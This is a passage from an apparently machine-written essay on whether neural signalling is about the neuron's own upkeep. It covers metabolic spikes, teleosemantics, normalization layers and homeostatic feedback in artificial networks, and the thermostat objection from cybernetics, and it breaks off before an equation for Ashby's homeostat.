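One can accept all these findings and still think that homeostasis only keeps the circuit's coding working. Many radios automatically increase their amplification when reception weakens, to keep the volume steady, but this doesn't make the music about the amplifier. Homeostatic plasticity could play the same role in a neuron. A receiving neuron has no obvious way to distinguish a slow change in the sending neuron's gain from a lasting change in that neuron's input.

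Metabolic spikes would not necessarily change this picture. Chintaluri and Vogels point out that a network with balanced excitation and inhibition can cancel stray spikes, leaving its coding unaffected. They also suggest that such spikes could improve coding, because a population of neurons that is already firing a little responds to a wider range of inputs. In either case, the spikes might benefit the neuron that fires them without carrying information about that neuron.

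The opposing view is that a neuron's signals serve partly to keep the cell alive. Chintaluri and Vogels call spikes "agnostic", meaning that one spike can meet both synaptic and metabolic demands. For example, some auditory neurons fire hundreds of times a second in silence, which might use up surplus energy, and a sound then raises that rate further. Counting only the increase as signalling leaves out most of the cell's spikes.

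Chintaluri and Vogels also speculate that spikes evolved partly to use up energy. A neuron that could make ATP quickly for sudden input would need a quick way to use it when the input stopped. Changing the number of mitochondria would be too slow, and a constant leak through the membrane would make the cell unresponsive. A brief, reversible change in voltage would avoid both problems, and evolution could later have adapted it for signalling. There is no direct evidence for this history. Even if it is true, using up energy need not be the function of spikes now. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm before they were used for flight.

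The two views are less opposed than they seem, because a spike could both maintain the neuron and carry a message. The heart, for example, pumps blood through its own muscle as well as the rest of the body, so its beating also helps keep it alive. Whether the spike's message is about the neuron depends on what makes a signal about something, which is the subject of theories of content.

### Covariation is too easy to find

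On the simplest theory, a signal is about whatever it varies with. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state R carries information about another state S if, given certain background conditions, R makes S certain and S was not already certain. *Informational Theories of Content* describes two problems with this proposal. Natural states hardly ever make one another certain, and the theory does not allow a signal to be wrong.

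Replacing certainty with probability solves the first problem. Suppose a neuron has an energy surplus half the time, and fires in 80% of the periods with a surplus and 40% of the periods without one. When it fires, the probability of a surplus rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%, so by this standard its spikes carry information about its energy state.

A neuron's spikes carry information about the cell's own condition, but they also carry information about the time of day, the neighbouring cells and anything else that varies with its firing. Rathkopf calls this kind of covariation "cheap" in *What kind of information is brain information?* Covariation therefore supports the claim that the cell's condition affects its firing, but not the claims that spikes have the function of signalling that condition or that they represent it.

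Neuroscientists measure something more specific than covariation. They estimate how much information a sensory neuron transmits about the kind of stimulus it responds to best. Rathkopf cites a frog's auditory neuron in which 90% of the variability in the spike train carried information about the stimulus, and a cricket's sensory neuron in which 50% did. The cell's own condition could account for some of the remaining variability, but so could other inputs or chance. Because the experimenter has chosen to measure information about the stimulus, the method treats any effect of the cell's condition as noise.

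Brette, in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, objects that information of this kind requires a reader who can relate the neural activity to the outside world. The same objection applies to information about the cell's internal state. A scientist who measures spikes and ATP together can learn how they are related, but a receiving neuron gets only the transmitter, with no separate measure of the sending cell's ATP.

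### Evolved functions and the receiver

Teleological theories also take the receiver into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they explain what a representation is about by the functions of the systems that produce or use it. These functions are usually understood as the effects for which the systems were selected. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version, what a representation is about depends on its user, or "consumer". *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first response helps them survive if there is a leopard, and the second if there is an eagle, so the first call represents a leopard and the second an eagle. A call can be false, because monkeys sometimes run into trees when there is no leopard.

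On this theory, a spike represents the sender's condition only if the receiver's response succeeds because the sender is in that condition. Most neurons fail this test. If a cell in the visual cortex helps an animal avoid a branch, the response succeeds because the branch is there, whatever the cell's ATP level.

The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that individual neurons are poor receivers of meaningful signals. A receiver has to be able to use signals to gain something from its surroundings and needs some flexibility in how it responds, and a neuron has little of either ability. Rathkopf takes up her related argument that behaviour depends on so many neurons that one neuron's spikes rarely have an effect from which we could infer a meaning.

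A neuron in Chintaluri and Vogels' simulated network might benefit from its neighbour's spikes, because they make it fire and use up its own surplus energy. But it fires whenever it gets enough input, so it has little flexibility in how it responds, and firing helps it only when it has a surplus. If the neighbour's spikes represent any cell's condition here, they represent that of the neuron receiving them.

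The fly's sleep neurons are a stronger case, because the circuitry that receives their signal puts the whole fly to sleep. What their spikes represent depends on the theory of representation. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat that learns to eat red things because in its surroundings they are edible and blue things are not. On Millikan's account, the activity of the relevant synapse represents something edible, because eating succeeds only if the thing is edible. The philosopher Karen Neander's account puts more weight on how a system produces the signal, and on that account the same activity represents something red.

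The sleep neurons' firing could represent damage in those cells by Neander's standard, since the potassium channel responds to that damage, while by Millikan's standard it represents a need for sleep. Sleep probably helps many other cells too, so the condition of the sleep neurons serves as a sample. The signal can be false, for example if a flash of light acting on the channel puts a fly to sleep when it doesn't need sleep.

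This is the best case for the representation claim, but it involves only one small group of cells. It may also be possible to describe it without mentioning representation, by saying that ROS change a channel, the neuron fires more and the fly sleeps. Talk of representation adds a standard for error, which is useful for describing the flash of light, but it doesn't add a step to the mechanism. Frances Egan makes a similar criticism of the account Shea gives in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, arguing that it leaves contents with no explanatory role.

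### Can a neuron's spikes be for the neuron?

Rathkopf raises a difficulty for the function claim. Bacteria have evolutionary interests because they leave descendants. A bacterium may release a signal that makes its neighbours form a protective film, and the film helps the sender. Most neurons never divide, so they leave no descendants, and natural selection can't favour one neuron over another in the same way.

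Garson and Papineau argue that a trait can get its function by helping something persist, even if that thing never reproduces. If two synapses reach the same target and only one survives because of a useful effect it has, producing that effect becomes its function. By the same reasoning, if neurons that fired spontaneously survived and similar silent ones died, spontaneous firing could acquire the function of keeping the cell alive. Chintaluri and Vogels propose silencing Purkinje cells to see if they die sooner. If they did, that would show that the cells need their spikes now, but not that silent neurons had ever died out in a normal brain, which this account of function also requires.

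A simpler reply is that DNA repair in neurons has the function of maintaining the cell, even though neurons don't pass their DNA on to offspring. It evolved because animals whose neurons repaired themselves left more offspring. Metabolic spikes could have evolved the same way. Their function would be to maintain the neuron, and they would have that function because it benefits the animal.

### Measuring what a correlation does for survival

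Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, leave evolutionary history out altogether. They define semantic information as the part of the correlation between a system and its environment that the system needs in order to keep existing. To find out whether a correlation matters, one compares what happens with it and without it:

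ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V is the system's viability, a measure of how far it still exists after a chosen time. In the actual case, the system's states x and the environment's states y start with their real joint distribution, p(x, y). In the scrambled case they start with p(x)p(y), so each state is as common as before but x and y are independent. For example, if birds that have hidden food were moved to random new forests, they would be more likely to die because their memories would no longer match the hiding places, whereas moving rocks to different fields would make almost no difference to the rocks.

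Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure viability by how low the system's entropy is, but they also allow it to be measured by the probability that the system is still in a state in which it can maintain itself. For ongoing signals, they scramble the continuing flow of information instead of the initial correlation between the system and its environment. They suggest extending the method to correlations between parts of one system, which would cover homeostasis. A neuron's spikes and its mitochondria are two such parts.

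In an invented example, a neuron fires at night when it has an energy surplus and by day when a predator is near. V is the probability of being alive after a month.

- If the daytime spikes match the predators, the animal has a 90% chance of surviving. If the same number of spikes come at random times, its chance is 80%.
- As long as the animal lives, the neuron is certain to survive if its night-time spikes match its surplus. If they don't, its chance is 80%.
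- If the neuron dies, other neurons take over its work, so the animal loses nothing.

The neuron's own chance of surviving the month is normally 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Scrambling its night-time spikes lowers this to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and scrambling its daytime spikes lowers it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

| Correlation scrambled | Loss if the system is the neuron | Loss if the system is the animal |
|---|---|---|
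| Spikes and energy surplus | 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |
| Spikes and predators | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |

Neural signalling is partly about the system's own upkeep if the system is the neuron, but not if it is the animal. Predators matter to both the neuron and the animal because the neuron dies when the animal does, though the animal can survive the neuron's death.

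The method can also separate the useful part of a correlation from the rest. If the neuron's spikes distinguished eight equally likely levels of ATP, they would carry 3 bits about its energy state. But if the neuron's survival depended only on whether ATP was in the upper or lower half of that range, only 1 of those bits would be semantic information.

A positive result would come close to establishing the function claim, but not the representation claim, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition doesn't require anything to receive the spikes. It also wouldn't show that the spikes evolved for this purpose.

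### Whose survival counts?

The zero in the table holds only if the animal has neurons to spare. Upkeep that makes no difference to the animal in one cell can be essential across the whole brain. If researchers could scramble the link between spikes and energy in every neuron at once, a fifth of the neurons might die, and the animal might die as a result. The fly has so few sleep neurons that losing even one or two could matter.

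A correlation could even help the animal while harming the neuron. In experiments by Rosa and colleagues, a surplus of electrons seemed to quiet the dopamine neurons that keep flies awake. If those neurons need to fire to protect themselves, quieting them harms them, so the correlation has negative value for the neuron. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would count this as misrepresentation. But quieting the neurons also helps the fly fall asleep, which may be what the fly needs.

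Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses both the system and the measure of viability. They suggest making the choice of system more objective by looking for the division of the world that gives the most semantic information. In the invented example, scrambling both correlations lowers the neuron's viability from 0.90 to 0.64, a drop of 0.26, and the animal's by only 0.10, so this measure would favour the neuron. But the example gives the animal only one useful correlation, and a real animal has a great many. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also leave open which measure would be best for this purpose. The rule might even select both the neuron and the animal, in which case both would be correct answers to the question of whose upkeep the signals serve.

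### The same argument for liver cells

All living cells maintain themselves, and many send signals. If self-maintenance makes a neuron's spikes about the neuron, it seems a liver cell's hormones should be about the liver cell. That sounds absurd, so perhaps self-maintenance isn't enough to make a cell's signals about the cell.

One reply is that a cell's signalling must itself help maintain the cell. It isn't enough for the cell to do both separately. A liver cell can store surplus fuel as glycogen, so it doesn't need to release hormones to get rid of the surplus. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, a neuron has no such store and spikes to use up the surplus. This reply works only if metabolic spikes exist.

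Another reply is that some ordinary cells do send signals about themselves. A cell infected by a virus releases interferon, and its neighbours respond by raising their defences. The sender's condition causes the signal, and the neighbours' response is useful because the sender is infected. Such cells fit the representation claim better than most neurons do. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that sending signals about themselves doesn't distinguish neurons from other cells.

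In *Nano-intentionality*, Fitch argues that all cells with a nucleus have a goal-directedness of their own, and that this is a necessary building block for cognition. A cell shows it by rearranging its structure in response to damage or to where nutrients are. The blog Conscious Entities (2008) objects that his account then relies largely on how neurons process information, which a computer might do equally well. Fitch can answer that a mind needs both the goal-directedness and the information processing, and that a liver lacks the processing. The liver is then a problem only for someone who thinks that upkeep is enough for a mind.

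## Normalization layers and adaptive thresholds in artificial networks

If a mind needs only the right information processing, a computer might have one, and computers already run artificial networks that keep their own activity in range. These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes on a number called its activation. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a task. Training can fail if activations grow or shrink too much from layer to layer, so most networks include normalization layers, which rescale activations to a fixed mean and spread, or to a fixed size.

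Researchers often compare normalization layers to homeostatic plasticity. How well the comparison holds depends on what a method measures and over what period, whether it feeds an error back, and who sets its target.

### Rescaling activations on the spot

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, give a formula that covers the common kinds of normalization:

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

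Here x is an activation, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a group of activations, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets γ and β, which stretch and shift the result. The methods differ in which activations they group together:

- Batch normalization takes one unit's activations across the N examples that the network processes together: μ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ and σ² = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ)².
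- Layer normalization takes all C units in a layer, for a single input: μ = (1/C) Σ xₖ and σ² = (1/C) Σ (xₖ − μ)².
- Root-mean-square (RMS) normalization also takes all C units but skips the mean: μ = 0 and σ² = (1/C) Σ xₖ².

Suppose a layer's four units have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their mean is 4 and their variance is (9 + 4 + 1 + 36)/4 = 12.5, so σ is about 3.54. With γ = 1 and β = 0, layer normalization gives −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. RMS normalization divides the activations by √28.5, or about 5.34, and gives 0.19, 0.37, 0.56 and 1.87.

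If the next input makes every activation ten times larger, the outputs stay the same. They also stay the same if the input after that brings back 1, 2, 3 and 10. The model neuron in the worked example behaved differently. When its drive returned, it fired at twice its set point because its gain still reflected the previous hours. Layer normalization isn't feedback, because it rescales each input's activations immediately, without using statistics from earlier inputs or comparing its output with a target to make further corrections.

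Layer normalization also gives no individual unit a set point. In a layer with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the third unit's output is −0.28. If the fourth activation falls to 2, the third unit's output rises to 1.41, although its own activation is still 3. A unit that is always less active than its neighbours remains less active than them after normalization.

Batch normalization comes closer to homeostasis because it holds each unit's own average steady. A unit with activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 across four examples has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so its outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If its activations halve during training, its outputs don't change. After training, however, the layer normally uses a mean and standard deviation saved from the training data. With those fixed at 5 and 2.24, the halved activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give −1.79, −1.34, −0.89 and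 −0.45, and the layer doesn't correct the lower average.

*Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, a study of selective listening, uses layer normalization for a related reason. Like layer normalization, sensory systems adjust their responses to the current stimulus, not to the distribution of stimuli during training. The closest biological match to layer normalization is therefore probably divisive normalization, which is distinct from homeostatic plasticity. In divisive normalization, the pooled activity of many neurons scales down each neuron's response almost immediately.

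In *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021) compare methods that act on single neurons, synapses, layers and whole networks. They argue that the artificial and biological methods are functionally equivalent because both push a network towards using all its neurons equally. This describes batch normalization reasonably well, but layer normalization can leave one unit dominant on every input. Two methods may also have the same effect even though only one of them uses feedback.

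*Streaming Normalization* (2016) describes a form of normalization in which each unit's scaling factors depend on its own past activity, and proposes it as a baseline model of synaptic scaling. In a simplified version, a unit divides its input by a running average of that input. After a long period with an input of 10, its output is 1. If the input halves, the output drops to 0.5, then gradually returns to 1 as the average falls to 5. If the input then returns to 10, the output jumps to 2.

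The cultures treated with baclofen showed the same dip, recovery and overshoot, so this pattern doesn't by itself prove that a system uses error feedback. A fault introduced after the division would be a better test. If the fault halves the unit's output, the running average of the unit's input doesn't change and the output stays halved, whereas a controller that measured the output would correct it.

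### Transformers that train without normalization

Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and engineers long regarded normalization layers as essential for training them. Zhu and colleagues replaced each one with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and α is a number that training adjusts. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10 become 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 1.00. The function computes no mean or spread, so each result depends only on that unit's activation.

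A standard image classifier reached 82.5% accuracy with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. The researchers also used Dynamic Tanh to train language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the largest finished with the same error as its counterpart with RMS normalization. However, the language models needed a carefully chosen starting value for α, and Dynamic Tanh did not work well as a replacement for batch normalization in an older type of image network.

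The idea came from plotting the inputs of trained normalization layers against their outputs. About 99% of the points lay on a nearly straight section, but the layers squashed the extreme values, which made the plot S-shaped. This happens because an extreme value also increases the number it is divided by. If three activations stay at 1, 2 and 3 while the fourth is x, RMS normalization turns the fourth into x/√((14 + x²)/4). That is 1.87 when x is 10 and just under 2 when x is 100, and never exceeds 2, the square root of the number of units. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a replacement called the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, which matches normalization's treatment of outliers more closely than Dynamic Tanh does.

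Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for better curves. The best they found was Derf(x) = erf(αx + s), where erf is another S-shaped function and training adjusts the shift s. It raised the image classifier's accuracy to 82.8% and also beat layer normalization at generating images and classifying DNA. Networks with Derf fitted their training data less closely than normalized ones, so the improvement came from handling new data better.

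A simpler result from the same search is more relevant to homeostasis. Training failed when a linear function replaced the normalization layers, but when that function's output was limited to between −1 and 1, the classifier reached 82.2% accuracy, almost as good as with layer normalization. A transformer may therefore need this step more to limit extreme values than to return values to a mean. A neuron's maximum firing rate sets a similar limit, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

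However, α behaved more like a regulator, falling when the spread of activations grew during training and rising when it shrank. Without α, accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 81.1%. The changes in α resemble a slow adjustment of gain, but the training objective contains no target for the spread. Training changes α only to reduce the network's error on its task, and α is fixed once training ends.

### Methods that feed an error back

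Engineers can give a unit a target by adding an activity penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + λ(a − a*)²

Here a is the unit's average activity, a* is its target and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is feedback, because each training step measures the gap between a and a* and pushes a towards a*. But training also reduces the task error, which can keep the unit from reaching its target. If the task error is (a − 0.5)² and a* is 0.1, the combined error and penalty are lowest at a = 0.3 when λ is 1, and at a = 0.2 when λ is 3. A controller that responds only to the current error can fall short of its target in a similar way.

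Adaptive thresholds can remove the error completely. They are common in spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. Suppose a unit's threshold rises by 19 small steps after each 10-millisecond interval with a spike and falls by 1 step after each interval without one. At 5 Hz, each second has 5 intervals with a spike and 95 without, so the threshold rises and falls by 95 steps. If the unit fires faster or slower than this, the threshold rises or falls until the rate returns to 5 Hz. The ratio of 19 to 1 sets this target rate, as the ratio of two reaction rates sets the calcium target in O'Leary and colleagues' model. In other spiking models, the threshold rises with each spike and then decays to a resting level, which restrains firing without returning it to a set rate.

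DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, uses feedback to balance the workload across its subnetworks, called experts. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to the eight with the highest scores. If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the chips that run them become a bottleneck and the other experts learn little. The model therefore adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received more tokens than average and rises by 0.001 if it received fewer.

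In a smaller example, four experts share 1,000 tokens, each token goes to one expert, and all biases start at zero. Experts A, B, C and D receive 400, 250, 200 and 150 tokens, an average of 250. A's bias then falls to −0.001, B's stays at zero, and C's and D's rise to 0.001. Before this update, a token that scores 0.5005 for A and 0.4995 for C would have gone to A. With the biases added, the scores are 0.4995 and 0.5005, so it goes to C. The bias affects only which expert the model chooses, not how much that expert's output counts.

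Each correction changes an expert's bias by the same amount, whether the expert is short of 1 token or 100. The bias therefore adds up only the direction of each error, and the loads can keep fluctuating around the average. DeepSeek switched off the updates for the last 500 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the finished model no longer adjusts its biases.

The same comparison can include a cortical neuron recovering its firing rate:

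| Method | What it measures | Over what period | Error fed back? | What sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and RMS normalization | Size or spread of a layer's activations | One input | No | The formula, with γ and β from training |
| Batch normalization | One unit's mean and spread | One batch, then fixed | No | The formula, with γ and β from training |
| Dynamic Tanh | Nothing beyond the activation itself | One input | No | No target |
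| Activity penalty | One unit's average activity | Usually one batch | Yes, during training | The engineer |
| Adaptive threshold | One unit's spikes | Many time steps | Yes | The engineer |
| Expert biases | Each expert's share of tokens | A running total over training | Yes, during training | The engineer |
| Firing rate homeostasis | Possibly calcium | Hours to days | Probably | Reaction rates in the cell, shaped by evolution |

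### A threshold that speeds up learning

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested whether homeostatic control changes how a network learns. Each of 1,000 units had a threshold θ, which changed after every batch of training examples:

θ ← θ + 0.01(p − 0.12)

Here p is the proportion of examples for which the unit was active, so the target was for it to be active for 12% of them. Apart from the sign, this is the rule that Reichert and colleagues used for the biases in their model of hallucinations. Leon also limited each threshold to between −2 and 2.

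The networks showed "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. In one task, each input was a list of 40 plus or minus signs, and the right answer was the product of the first three. A plain network fitted all its training examples after 70 passes through the data but took 137 to get every new example right. With the homeostatic threshold, it took 69. Keeping only the strongest 35% of connections instead reduced the number to 43, and combining the two methods reduced it to 22.

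In a harder task, in which some labels were wrong, plain networks never classified every new example correctly within 5,000 training steps, but networks with the homeostatic threshold did so after about 2,570. Removing connections could substitute for homeostasis here too. Leon tested 12 types of network with 35% of their connections and no homeostasis. All of them reached 90% accuracy, and seven reached 100%.

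Some units settled far from 12%. In the type of network that learned the sign task fastest, 83% of units responded to no examples when Leon measured them, while average activity across all units was about 14%, so the remaining units must have responded to about four examples in five. Leon interprets the silent units as a sign that the network had compressed its solution, which needed only about seven units.

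That may be true, but the rule should have lowered the silent units' thresholds until they became active. One possible explanation is that most units had lost nearly all their input connections and so responded the same way to every example. Such a unit could average 12% only by responding to every example in 12% of batches and to none in the rest. If 95% of units did this, about 84% would be silent at any moment, close to what Leon measured. Those units would meet their set point while carrying no information about the input.

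Leon's results come from two artificial tasks and networks with a single hidden layer. With Adam, a more modern training method, learning was generally worse and progressed differently. The thresholds also stop changing when training ends. Leon suggests applying the same principle to large language models, for example by regulating each expert's share of tokens. DeepSeek-V3's biases already do this.

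### Why Hebbian learning needs a fast brake

Most artificial networks do not need homeostasis to stop runaway growth, because training works to reduce an error and its corrections tend to shrink as the error does. Hebb's rule has no error to reduce. A network that learns by it needs a brake, and a simple model shows why the brake has to be fast. Let u be the fraction by which a neuron's firing exceeds its set point, and z a running average of u over a time τ:

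du/dt = au − hz

τ dz/dt = u − z

Here au is the Hebbian growth and hz is the homeostatic brake. The excess dies away only if the brake is stronger than the growth (h > a) and the averaging time is shorter than the growth's time constant (τ < 1/a).

Suppose the excess would multiply by about 2.7 every minute without a brake, so the growth rate a is 1 per minute. The average can then cover at most one minute. A 10-hour average is 600 times too long, and a stronger brake doesn't help. By the time the average reflects the excess, firing is far above the set point. The brake then pushes it far below, and each swing is larger than the last.

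Synaptic scaling takes hours, whereas Zenke and Gerstner's simulations needed feedback within seconds to minutes. Slower or less frequent learning would allow slower feedback. An engineer can slow learning by choosing a smaller learning step, but an animal may need to learn from a single event.

Instant normalization could also give a slow process such as synaptic scaling time to catch up with strengthening synapses. If dividing by the activity of neighbouring neurons holds a neuron's output steady, its synapses keep strengthening, but by the same amount each minute instead of exponentially.

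Another option is to build the stabilizing mechanism into the learning rule, as Oja's rule does. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) adds this rule to ordinary training. The overall size of the activations then stayed stable across a network's nine hidden layers without a separate normalization step. The proof covers only linear networks, in which each unit's output is proportional to its total input, but the same effect appeared in experiments with nonlinear networks.

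*Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) combines four rules to address the timescale problem, labelled as acting over 5 milliseconds, 2 seconds, 5 minutes and at least an hour. The fastest rule reduces extreme activations by 5%, and the two-second rule moves a simulated calcium level towards a target. The five-minute rule multiplies weights by 0.996 when activity is too high and by 1.004 when it is too low. The slowest rule shrinks weights by 0.1% when performance drops or the weights become too large or uneven.

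On an image classification test with 100 categories, this network scored 65.0%, compared with 61.3% for an earlier version with one timescale. On a protein classification task the scores were 77.1% and 75.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The network scored below the best published results on three tasks involving citations between papers and on one involving HIV. Hakim also reports that the four-rule networks never failed in tests where competing methods failed 4 times on one dataset and 32 on another.

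Hakim's results warrant caution for several reasons. Training on the protein data took 54 seconds, so the labels of five minutes and an hour can't refer to real time. The "health" score, which rose by up to 138%, partly measures how uniform the calcium levels and weights are, and the rules act directly on both. Hakim also describes performance "enhancements" of up to 5% but doesn't make clear whether the reported scores include them, and many of the gains are smaller than 5%. The networks were trained with Adam rather than Hebb's rule, so the results can't show whether the four rules would solve the timescale problem.

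## The thermostat objection

A household thermostat returns a room to a set temperature, much as DeepSeek-V3's biases return each expert's workload to the average during training. If this kind of regulation were enough for a mind, both would have one. The thermostat objection uses this point against theories that explain mind or experience by homeostasis:

1. If keeping a variable near a set point is enough for mind or experience, then a thermostat has a mind or experience.
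2. A thermostat has neither.
3. Therefore, keeping a variable near a set point is not enough.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Pointing out that a thermostat uses only on-off control doesn't help much, because a car's cruise control can use integral control and seems no more likely than a thermostat to have a mind.

Mind and experience need separate treatment, though. If a belief is only a state that guides a system's actions, a thermostat could have beliefs without experiencing anything. Much of the debate has been about purposes and beliefs, so it settles less about experience than one might expect.

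### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a simple machine can have a purpose comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that scientists should use "teleology" to mean purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

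They define behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. It is also teleological if the remaining distance from that condition controls it, as when a torpedo steers by signals from its target. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, even though someone designed the clock for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for signals from the frog to correct it. The essay doesn't mention thermostats, but a thermostat fits the definition of teleological behaviour, since the gap between the actual and the set temperature controls the heater.

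Rosenblueth and his co-authors deliberately ignored an object's internal organisation, and they did not claim that a torpedo experiences anything. Yet they based the concept of purpose on people's awareness of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the goal but not which muscles to contract. Their definition requires only that something pursue a goal, not that it be aware of doing so.

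The philosopher Hans Jonas replied that such machines have no purposes of their own, because they need nothing. A thermostat is undamaged when someone switches it off, whereas an animal that stops eating soon dies. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas thought that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose scientifically, and that the reality of purpose rests on how we experience it.

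Jonas's reply gives a reason beyond intuition for denying that a thermostat has a mind. But having needs may not be enough for experience either. A plant needs water, and most people doubt that it feels thirst.

### Three beliefs and a goal

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ascribed beliefs as well as purposes to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also gave it the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that he defended this "partly as a provocation", since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs.

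McCarthy's test for ascribing beliefs to a machine was whether doing so helps people describe it, predict what it will do or repair it. The beliefs should respond to observation, be reasonably consistent and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. He preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which rules out beliefs for stones. On his account, a thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

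McCarthy used his own heating system to show how talking about a thermostat's beliefs could be useful. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken, and the problem turned out to be a valve that had stuck open. He concluded that a better system would detect whether its actions had succeeded and monitor "its own state of health".

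Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took the thermostat as a reason to reject the whole approach. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument, but added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. If thermostats had beliefs, he wrote, mind would be everywhere, and a theory of mind would fail to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers. He argued that people say a thermostat "perceives" a change because tools extend their users' purposes.

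In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy answered that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He argued that telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool" it into turning off the furnace makes good use of what the child already understands about minds, but that there is no similar reason to say that a light switch has beliefs. He compared thermostats to 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had at most one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

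This answers the charge that mind would be everywhere, but it makes belief depend on what is useful to the person describing the machine. Experience can't depend on that, because a person in pain is in pain whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. Searle's attack doesn't settle whether a thermostat has experience either, because the passage is about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support his later conclusions about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program can understand a story without being conscious, or that a robot could be conscious without understanding language. The premise that a thermostat has no experience therefore needs separate support.

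### What it might be like to be a thermostat

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, the philosopher David Chalmers responds to Lloyd's use of a small artificial network as a model of conscious experience. He asks why, if a network with five units will do, a thermostat would not, since it is much like a network with one unit. A thermostat distinguishes hot from cold, and one can imagine a badly damaged creature that experiences only that difference.

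The comparison is partly a joke at Lloyd's expense, but Chalmers also argues for it. Most of the proposed requirements for experience seem too strict. If a creature had to be able to report its experiences, dogs and cats would have none. If it had to think about them, a person would not experience the edges of the visual field while attending to something else. The essential part of human colour vision seems to be that the brain makes certain distinctions and uses them to control behaviour. A very simple system can do that too, so it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

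In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers develops a speculative theory in which experience goes with information in general. A thermostat would have very simple experiences, corresponding to its few internal states. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, Brette describes integrated information theory as a later mathematical version of this idea, and calls it a radical form of panpsychism because it gives some degree of consciousness to almost everything. Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, also proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis.

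Accepting that a thermostat has experience avoids the objection but offers little support to a theory based on homeostasis. A street lamp that turns on at dusk, with its sensor shielded from its own light, distinguishes light from dark and acts on the difference. It doesn't regulate anything, though, because its action has no effect on what it measures. Chalmers' reasoning supports attributing experience to the lamp as much as to a thermostat. If both have experience, it is because of how they handle information, and the thermostat's feedback is irrelevant.

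### A machine that changes how it regulates

A thermostat wired backwards would turn on the heat in a warm room, and the room would get hotter and hotter. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat that could recover from this kind of fault. It consisted of connected units, each with a moving part whose position affected the others.

The homeostat had two feedback loops. In the faster one, the units continually acted on one another. The slower loop acted only when an essential variable went outside the limits the machine had to keep it within. The machine then changed its own connections at random. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine came to rest only when it found a way of behaving that kept the variable within its limits. Ashby called this ability ultrastability.

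*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives an equation for the movement of each unit:

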